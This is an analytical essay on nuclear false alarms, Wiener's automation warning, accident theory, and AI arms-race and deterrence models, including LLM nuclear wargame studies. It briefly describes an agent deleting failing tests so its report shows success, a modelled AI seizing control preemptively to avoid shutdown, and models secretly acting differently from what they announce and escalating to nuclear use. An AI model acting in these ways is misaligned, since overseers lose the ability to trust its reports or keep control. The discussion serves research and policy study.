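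On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed another massive attack, this one simulated. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the precise failure. The usual story, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, is that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer, which *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls a distortion.

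Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers cancelled the alert because neither the radars nor the satellites showed any missiles, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". NORAD had been testing software on the same computers it used for real warnings. GAO reports that NORAD afterwards installed a separate test centre for $16 million.

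The alarms of June 1980 came from a dummy message that NORAD constantly sent the other command posts to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that composed these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) add in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that NORAD had no display of what it was sending. When SAC telephoned to ask about the missiles on its screen, NORAD's staff therefore said that they saw none.

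*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents. The documents differ on some details, so the times are approximate.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. |
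| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. |
| 2:29 | SAC's screen has cleared. The crews shut down the engines but stay aboard. |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles. |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles launched from submarines. |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference, the lowest of three levels. |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
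| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. |
| 2:51 | The airborne command post of the US Pacific Command takes off. |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat. |
| 2:57 | The conference ends. SAC ends its own alert a minute later. |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that they had recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. SAC and the Pentagon could check the sensor readings for themselves because the satellites and one of the radar systems sent data directly to them as well as to NORAD.

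Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to its backup computer and later changed the format of the dummy message.

The chip may not fully explain the false alarms. Podvig points out that a stray 2 cannot account for the 6 missiles shown on one screen on 6 June, or for the 9,000 that appeared briefly at another command post on 28 May. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

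In the best-known story about these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the president, the aide reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely because the June alarm began in the middle of the night and most of its false numbers, like the 2,200 in the story, consisted of twos and zeros.

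The best available guess is that the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 also had a natural cause. A new satellite was monitoring American missile fields for the infrared light of rocket exhaust, and the system reported first one launch and eventually five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were in line that night. High clouds over the base could then have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

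Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The ground radars also showed nothing, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Petrov also had reason to distrust the satellite system. It had entered service before it was fully ready, and he spent most of his working time adjusting its software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The Soviet Union later added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle.

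Petrov made a good decision, but the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. Several levels of command stood between him and any order to launch, and Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

Accounts also differ on how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war in June 1980, while GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions can be accurate, because starting a bomber's engines falls far short of sending it to attack. The more worrying evidence is that the duty officer escalated the alert by calling in senior commanders when every command post was already convinced that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater thought he had done it to close the incident properly.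 Podvig finds this far too generous and thinks that the staff followed the checklist against their own judgment.

False alarms were also routine. In the 18 months to June 1980, the command posts held 3,850 missile display conferences, 147 of them to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four led to a threat assessment conference. The sensors had to be sensitive enough not to miss a real launch, so they also picked up many other things. Staff who see thousands of harmless signals learn to recognise them, but may also become complacent. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, feared this after the 1979 alarm.

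### Kahn's Doomsday Machine and Perimeter

In each of these cases, someone had time to disbelieve a computer. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, had already imagined a weapon that would allow no such time. In *On Thermonuclear War*, published in the year of the Thule alarm, he described a Doomsday Machine that could destroy all human life. It would be buried deep underground and connected to a computer and to sensors across the United States. If the sensors detected, for example, five nuclear explosions over the country, the computer would set it off. Petrov later dismissed a warning because it showed only five missiles, but Kahn's machine would have left no one to judge whether so small an attack made sense.

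Kahn meant the Doomsday Machine as a test of ideas about deterrence. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. The machine did well on most of this list, since nobody could doubt that it would retaliate, but it failed on control. Kahn argued that even if an accident were very unlikely, a single failure would automatically kill too many people. This argument also raised a problem for ordinary nuclear strategy, because anyone who rejected the machine had to explain how many deaths a less extreme deterrent could risk.

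The Soviet Union later built something similar. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them and cut their communications before they could order retaliation, so in the 1980s they developed a system known as Perimeter to make retaliation possible anyway. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos, but only after certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership.

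Perimeter was therefore only semi-automatic, and it would have fired the existing Soviet arsenal rather than a device designed to kill everyone. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was still uneasy that it gave so few people the power to launch and automated so much of the rest. The system may still have been operating in the early 1990s, but without the Russian records its history is uncertain. Perimeter might have made leaders less likely to launch on an unconfirmed warning, since they could be sure that retaliation would follow even if they waited.

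Stanley Kubrick read Kahn while preparing *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because nobody has announced it. Film also influenced policy. After watching *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a NORAD computer, President Reagan asked his military advisers whether this could really happen, and the resulting review led to a directive on computer security in 1984. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) and *The Terminator* (1984) both show defence computers turning on the people who built them. They made the idea familiar, but a resemblance between their plots and later arguments about AI does not show that the arguments came from the films.

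### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He published his warning, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), in *Science* in May 1960, five months before the Thule alarm. The false alarms came from wrong information, but Wiener was worried about a machine that worked as its builders intended.

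Wiener began by rejecting the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and correct it. His evidence was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). The program gave numerical weights to features of the board, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, then used the record of past games to find the weights most closely associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the features and the learning method, but could not predict the resulting strategy.

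Wiener also argued that a machine may act so fast that people understand what it does too late, even if they can understand all of it. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall only after hitting it. The operator must be able to stop the machine and also know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared an operator who lacks this knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have working muscles but fall because they can't feel the position of their limbs.

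The machine may also cause harm by doing exactly what it was told. Wiener illustrated this with tales about magic, including W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after a factory machine kills his son. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory set to maximise production, whose owner goes bankrupt because he discovers the huge stock of unsold bottles six months too late.

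Wiener then used "push-button war" as an example that combined speed, learning and literalness. He thought that simpler automatic devices were probably already in use and that learning machines might well follow. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them. It would have to practise on war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that when people can't intervene in time, they must be sure that they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

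Wiener's own text shows that nuclear command influenced his argument. It gave him the case with the highest stakes, where there might be no second chance. But his evidence that machines could surprise their makers came from checkers programs, and the idea of a wish granted too literally came from folklore. He also cited Samuel Butler, who wrote long before the atomic bomb.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He denied that machines have a will of their own, arguing that their apparent intentions are either the programmer's or follow from rules the programmer laid down. Lovelace had made much the same objection, which Turing had tried to answer ten years earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he later praised one of Wiener's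 earlier papers as level-headed but still complained of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel was right that a program's behaviour follows from its instructions and data, and this matters for deciding who is responsible. But it does not answer Wiener, whose main examples don't need a machine with a will. The bottle factory, for instance, ruins its owner by following his instructions. Samuel's best defence was that the machines of 1960 did narrow jobs and their users could switch them off.

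The computer scientist Stuart Russell later quoted Wiener's sentence about purpose in *Human Compatible* (2019) and built on it to argue that machines that pursue fixed objectives are dangerous because people can't specify their objectives completely. The quotation documents Russell's debt to Wiener. A forum post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, is weaker evidence of influence. It notes a "strong overlap" between Wiener's article and discussions of AI risk, which shows only that someone noticed the likeness afterwards.

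### Computer scientists against automated war

By the early 1980s, some computer scientists were worried about what the military expected from computers. In 1981, researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started an electronic mailing list about the danger of nuclear war. It grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an organisation whose members argued from their own experience that large programs always contain errors.

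In 1983, President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet missiles that would be partly based in space. Computers would have to find the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons and check the results, all within minutes. David Parnas, a leading software engineer, joined a government panel on the project's computing and resigned in 1985. He explained why in a series of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

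Parnas argued that nobody could trust the shield's software. Programmers usually make software reliable by using it, finding the errors and correcting them. The shield's software would have to work the first time, against weapons and tactics its programmers couldn't know in advance, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions. A war would also be over before anyone could fix a mistake. He concluded that AI and automatic programming would not help, because someone would still have to specify what the system should do in situations nobody had foreseen.

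The rest of the panel Parnas had left, known as the Eastport Study Group, thought the problem was manageable. They proposed a looser system whose parts could fight independently, so one error would be less likely to disable everything. This is a good reply to the fear of total collapse, but not to Parnas's point about testing, because independent parts can still share a mistaken assumption about what the enemy will do.

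Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, extended the argument to warning systems in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). He used the false alarms as evidence that no known method could make such systems reliable enough for a country to launch its missiles in response to their warnings. Better engineering would help, but he thought the main remedies were political, beginning with policies that don't require a quick decision. Plans to launch under attack had become part of American war planning in the late 1970s. Blair thought these plans had weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was really under way.

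### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow had meanwhile developed a more general theory of such failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack to stop it. By "normal", Perrow meant built into the system, not frequent. He also warned that safety devices add parts and connections, which can fail in new ways. NORAD's dummy message, sent only to check that the lines worked, is an example.

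Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that had few accidents. They found that these organisations made safety a priority, built in backups, trained constantly and let junior staff act on what they saw. Their approach became known as high-reliability theory.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the record to favour high-reliability theory, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident, but he found a history of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that organisations were bad at learning from these close calls. Defence officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than ask why one small fault could put bombers on alert.

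The false alarms partly support both theories. Independent sensors and trained people caught every error, as high-reliability theory predicts. But the June alarms came from a safety feature, and the test meant to find the fault set off a second alert. A good record may also owe something to luck. Sagan pointed out that a false alarm could have gone much worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failures, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines as part of troop training, and the apparent path of one led American commanders to call a threat assessment conference.

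Making the staff more sceptical of warnings would reduce the chance of an accidental war but raise the chance of missing a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy could deliberately cause false alarms before attacking, to exploit the confusion.

AI safety researchers have used both theories. Matthijs Maas argued in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018) that AI systems can have the complexity and tight coupling that Perrow described, so governments should expect accidents and plan for them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also treats accidents in complex systems as hard to avoid, but recommends that AI developers adopt the habits of high-reliability organisations. These are documented borrowings from accident research, much of which grew out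 of work on nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

### Human control

Governments have responded to AI mainly by promising to keep people in charge. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

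The American commitment of 2022 was broader in that it also covered the information on which the decision rests. In all four alarms, people controlled the decision, but machines gave them false information. Podvig therefore thinks that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". In June 1980, officers could see from their own sensor displays that there was no attack, but they still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. Podvig asks what would have happened if a sophisticated AI had produced a full assessment instead. Calling NORAD would not have helped if NORAD didn't know how the AI had reached its conclusion.

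A convincing false warning would also lack the signs that showed the older ones were false. The numbers of June 1980 made no sense as an attack, and they differed between command posts. An AI system that combined data from every sensor might produce a plausible picture and send the same one to everybody. AI could also help by recognising moonrise or sunlit clouds, but staff would still need separate access to the original data to check its answers.

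The older idea of an accident fits only some of the ways AI can go wrong. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could affect each other in ways nobody planned, and Perrow's theory would apply well to them. It applies less well to an agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests that fail. No part has broken, so replacing a chip would not fix the problem. Wiener described this kind of failure in 1960. It can be harder to notice than a false alarm because the test report shows success.

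## Deterrence and arms races

Early Cold War strategists worried more about a deliberate attack than about faulty equipment. A first strike aims to destroy the enemy's weapons before they can be used. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives, and deterrence depends on being able to carry one out. In 1954, Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND found that a surprise attack could destroy much of the American bomber force on the ground. A hundred bombers parked on five airfields are a tempting target, and their owner has a reason to use them early in a crisis, before they can be destroyed, whereas a few submarines that nobody can find avoid both problems. Strategic stability therefore depends more on whether weapons would survive an attack than on how many there are.

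Two states can also end up in an arms race when neither wants to attack. One state arms to feel safer, its neighbour feels less safe and arms too, and the first state then needs more weapons. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Even a purely defensive weapon can cause it. A missile shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival had left after a first strike, so the rival may see the shield as preparation for one.

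### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In 1950, the RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised a game to test John Nash's new idea of equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only his own choice. The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker later gave the game its story and its name, the prisoner's dilemma. In the story, the police question two prisoners separately, and each can shorten his own sentence by informing on the other.

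In an arms race, each country chooses whether to build a weapon or hold back. The table shows how two countries might score the outcomes, with A's score first and higher scores better. It also shows the stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each is tempted to leave and catch a hare alone.

| Country A | Country B | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
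|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Holds back | Builds | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Builds | Holds back | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Builds | Builds | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A scores higher by building, both when B holds back (4 instead of 3) and when B builds (2 instead of 1). The same is true of B, so both build and score 2, although they would each have scored 3 if both had held back. In the stag hunt, A wants to build only if it expects B to build. With these scores, holding back is the better choice for A if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too.

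An arms race is a prisoner's dilemma if each country would rather be ahead than have neither build. It is a stag hunt if each wants the weapon only because the other might get it. The two can look the same from outside but need different remedies. Inspections and reassurance may be enough to end a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country still gains by building even if it knows its rival is holding back, so a remedy has to change the payoffs.

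Flood and Dresher's own experiment showed that people do not always play the equilibrium. Two colleagues, Armen Alchian and John Williams, played a version of the game 100 times for small change, and both men cooperated in 60 of the rounds. Repetition encourages cooperation because each player can punish the other in the next round. Most arms races are like repeated games because they go on for years, but a weapon that settled the contest at once would leave no next round. Some people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, to be such a weapon.

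Researchers now use these games to test AI systems. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) treats races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one scenario, a model advises a defence minister on whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating development, while Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the limit.

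A security dilemma could also arise between people and an AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or shut it down, and the AI chooses whether to stay peaceful or seize control. Peace can be an equilibrium, but so can mutual attack, because an AI that expects a shutdown has more reason to act first.

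### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied game theory to an AI race in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to decide the future. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.8, its AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

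A team scores 1 for winning safely and 0 for a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that their abilities are 0.7 and 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, its total would be 0.2, and its rival could win by choosing a safety just below 0.3. The rival would do so, because a chance of almost 30 per cent of a safe victory is better than nothing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, where its rival can't win even with no precautions. That leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose a safety of 0.4.

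Surprisingly, the teams can be safer when they know less. Suppose that enmity is 1 and that abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own ability, both choose a safety of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If both abilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages one third, so the average risk rises to 67 per cent. Information makes the leader more careful only when its lead exceeds 0.5, which happens in one case out of four. More competitors also increase the risk. With three teams that know nothing about their abilities, safety falls to one third.

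These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that the race has one winner, precautions always slow a team down, and the teams can't make agreements. The model shows that openness about progress doesn't always make a race safer, but not that a real race would be this dangerous.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AGI race directly with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I a fixed cost of acting. A first strike pays only if the value of winning is greater than

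[I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π

If D is 100 and I is negligible, an attack is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds 11 when π is 0.9, or 900 when π is 0.1. A reliable second strike makes π small, and more destructive weapons make D larger, so both discourage an attack. In the paper's AGI race, D does not affect the decision to wait, however large it is, because a country that waits is still exposed to a disaster caused by its rival's AI.

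This conclusion depends on the assumption that waiting does not make a disaster less likely. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, waiting does make one less likely, because a leader with nobody close behind can take full precautions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If a country thinks it would probably lose control of such an AI, it may prefer that nobody build one, itself included. The race is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about racing therefore concerns how likely governments think they are to lose control.

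### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that countries deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument and answered its critics. It has five main premises:

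1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps by overcoming their nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger.
2. Other states could not trust its promises, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could tell when the project was becoming dangerous.
4. They could stop it by cyberattack, by cutting off its supply of chips or by bombing its data centres.
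5. A state that expected this would hold back or agree to inspections.

Critics have questioned the first premise because the United States and China seem to be only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be decisive once AI does the research itself, so the premise depends on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. The second premise is the most plausible because, as they point out, an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. The other three premises need closer comparison with nuclear deterrence.

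**Observability.** Satellites can count missile silos, and radar can detect a launch, though it has also mistaken the moon for one. A large data centre is also easy to see, but a better algorithm running inside it is not. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that spying and later inspections could improve it. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the problem, but it makes errors more dangerous because a wrong estimate could lead to an attack on a harmless project.

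A nuclear explosion is an unmistakable signal to retaliate. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond, and that MAIM in its original form falls short. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out fully autonomously. Abecassis objects that recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years.

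They also argue that a red line can be vague. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. That is a fair point about sudden and obvious attacks, but AI research becomes automated one task at a time, so a government might cross the line without noticing, or claim that it had not reached it.

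**Credible sabotage.** Hendrycks and Khoja note that the leading AI projects need huge data centres, which give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that most laboratories have poor security. But a threat of sabotage is credible only if the country making it is willing to attack as well as able to. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so if either bombed the other's data centres, it could start a nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether a country could keep sabotaging a project that its rival kept rebuilding, and whether governments would prepare the means of sabotage in time.

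In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make the most damaging objection, which is that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to stop its AI project. A country that stops loses the project, just as it would if the sabotage succeeded. If sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, carrying on still leaves a 10 per cent chance of success. The main reasons to stop are the money that would be wasted on a sabotaged project and the danger of a wider war.

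The best answer is to threaten countries only over the most dangerous research. A country could then comply and still keep a valuable AI programme, which it would risk losing if it defied the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest this when they recommend tying threats to intelligence recursion. They add that even a country determined to race would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down.

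In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation that makes MAD work. They also doubt that a victim could always tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need retaliation because it is preemptive, meaning that a country disrupts a dangerous project before it succeeds. They also think a country can fear sabotage without knowing who might carry it out. However, they describe early sabotage as a message that a rival has crossed a line, and such a message is hard to understand if nobody knows who sent it.

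The reply about preemption is correct, but it also shows why MAIM would be less stable than MAD. A country with hidden submarines can wait, because it can still retaliate tomorrow, but one that relies on sabotage has to act while its rival's project is still vulnerable or it may lose the chance for good. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want countries to avoid protecting their data centres in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation. Unlike MAD, which leaves cities exposed but protects the weapons, MAIM works only if the most valuable strategic asset stays exposed. Wohlstetter worried that American bombers were exposed in the same way.

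MAIM borrowed from nuclear strategy, as its name shows, but Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel "pedagogical" and say their case rests on the features of AI. They also argue that without MAIM, frightened states would attack each other's projects anyway, with fewer rules. That is a reasonable argument for agreeing on warnings and inspections, but it doesn't show that MAIM's threats would deter anyone.

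### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave when they play the leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself.

On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They then acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne based them on the 44 steps of Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side was told.

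At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, and a simulated accident turned it into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

Nuclear threats also failed to deter most of the time. After any nuclear move, including a threat, the opponent backed down in 25 per cent of cases. After actual nuclear use, it did so in 18 per cent of cases according to Payne's main text and 14 per cent according to his appendix. In one game, two copies of Claude mostly treated each other's threats as credible, but the game still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh.

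Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 was cautious in the open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models. When the scenario had a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. This suggests that a safety test without time pressure could miss dangerous behaviour. But the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of the deadline.

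In *Do AIs Use Nukes 95% of the Time?*, the historian Joseph Campo says he thinks the scenarios explain much of the models' use of nuclear weapons. He quotes one in which the models were told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and another in which losing meant the execution of the country's leaders. He points out that American leaders faced nothing so extreme in the Cuban missile crisis, and that several of Kennedy's advisers still wanted to attack.

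The criticism is strong and rules out using the 95 per cent figure as a forecast, but it doesn't explain all the results. In a scenario about protecting an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, so the choice of model also mattered. With so few games, the study is better evidence that models can differ widely than of how any one of them would usually behave. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control.

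The models' explanations of their moves referred to credibility, resolve and escalation, much like those of Cold War strategists. Payne suggests the models may have learned this from strategic writing in their training data. If so, nuclear strategy has influenced AI systems directly, as well as the people who write about them.

### Mistaken races and real ones

Some historians, including Harvard's Benjamin Wilson in his 2026 book *Strange Stability*, doubt that the experts who taught governments to think about stability were disinterested. According to Matias, in an essay also called *Strange Stability*, Wilson describes how much of Cold War science was funded under a "doctrine of development without deployment". In this account, experts advised the government and campaigned for arms control in public while working privately for weapons makers, and they could use "stability" to mean whatever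 they needed it to mean.

One of Wilson's examples is a 1968 article in *Scientific American* by the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, which became famous as a case against missile defence. Their first draft had supported missile defence, but the magazine's editors pushed them towards opposing it. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Matias, who studies technology policy, thinks "safety" and "alignment" may now serve AI companies the way "stability" served those experts.

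Wilson's comparison is an analogy he drew later, and a financial interest does not make an argument wrong. Bombers crowded onto a few airfields were vulnerable regardless of who paid for the study. Wilson's history is still a good reason to ask what someone means by "stability" and who would profit from it.

The missile gap shows how an arms race can begin with a mistake. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American officials feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence, using satellite photographs, had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead but still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

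Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl used this history in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022 to warn against claims of new arms races. They also cited the Manhattan Project, which began largely from fear of a German bomb. Germany had given up on a full-scale effort by mid-1942, so the Americans had almost no competitor for most of the war. In the stag hunt, a country that wrongly believes its rival is building will build too, which may give the rival a real reason to do the same.

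*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) argues that the United States risks making this mistake with China. It describes three dangers, the first two of which are familiar from earlier arms races. The United States might lose the race, or the race might cause a war, perhaps because one side feared that its nuclear weapons would soon be useless. The third danger is that competitors might neglect safety and lose control of AI, in which case neither country would win.

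They find little sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is racing to superintelligence. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China.

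There is also a strong case for taking the race seriously. A government could be racing in secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. Satellites helped correct US estimates of Soviet missiles in 1961, but they cannot detect progress in algorithms. China's AI is close enough to America's that a change of policy in Beijing could quickly matter. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the competition will intensify. In 2024, a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Although the missile gap did not exist in 1961, the Soviet Union later built up its forces, and by the early 1970s it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

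Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in 2024 that the United States should try to stay well ahead so that it could slow down for safety when necessary. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model partly supports him, because a larger lead allows more precautions. But the lead helps only if the leader uses it to take those precautions, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. They also note that China might attack before the United States could finish.

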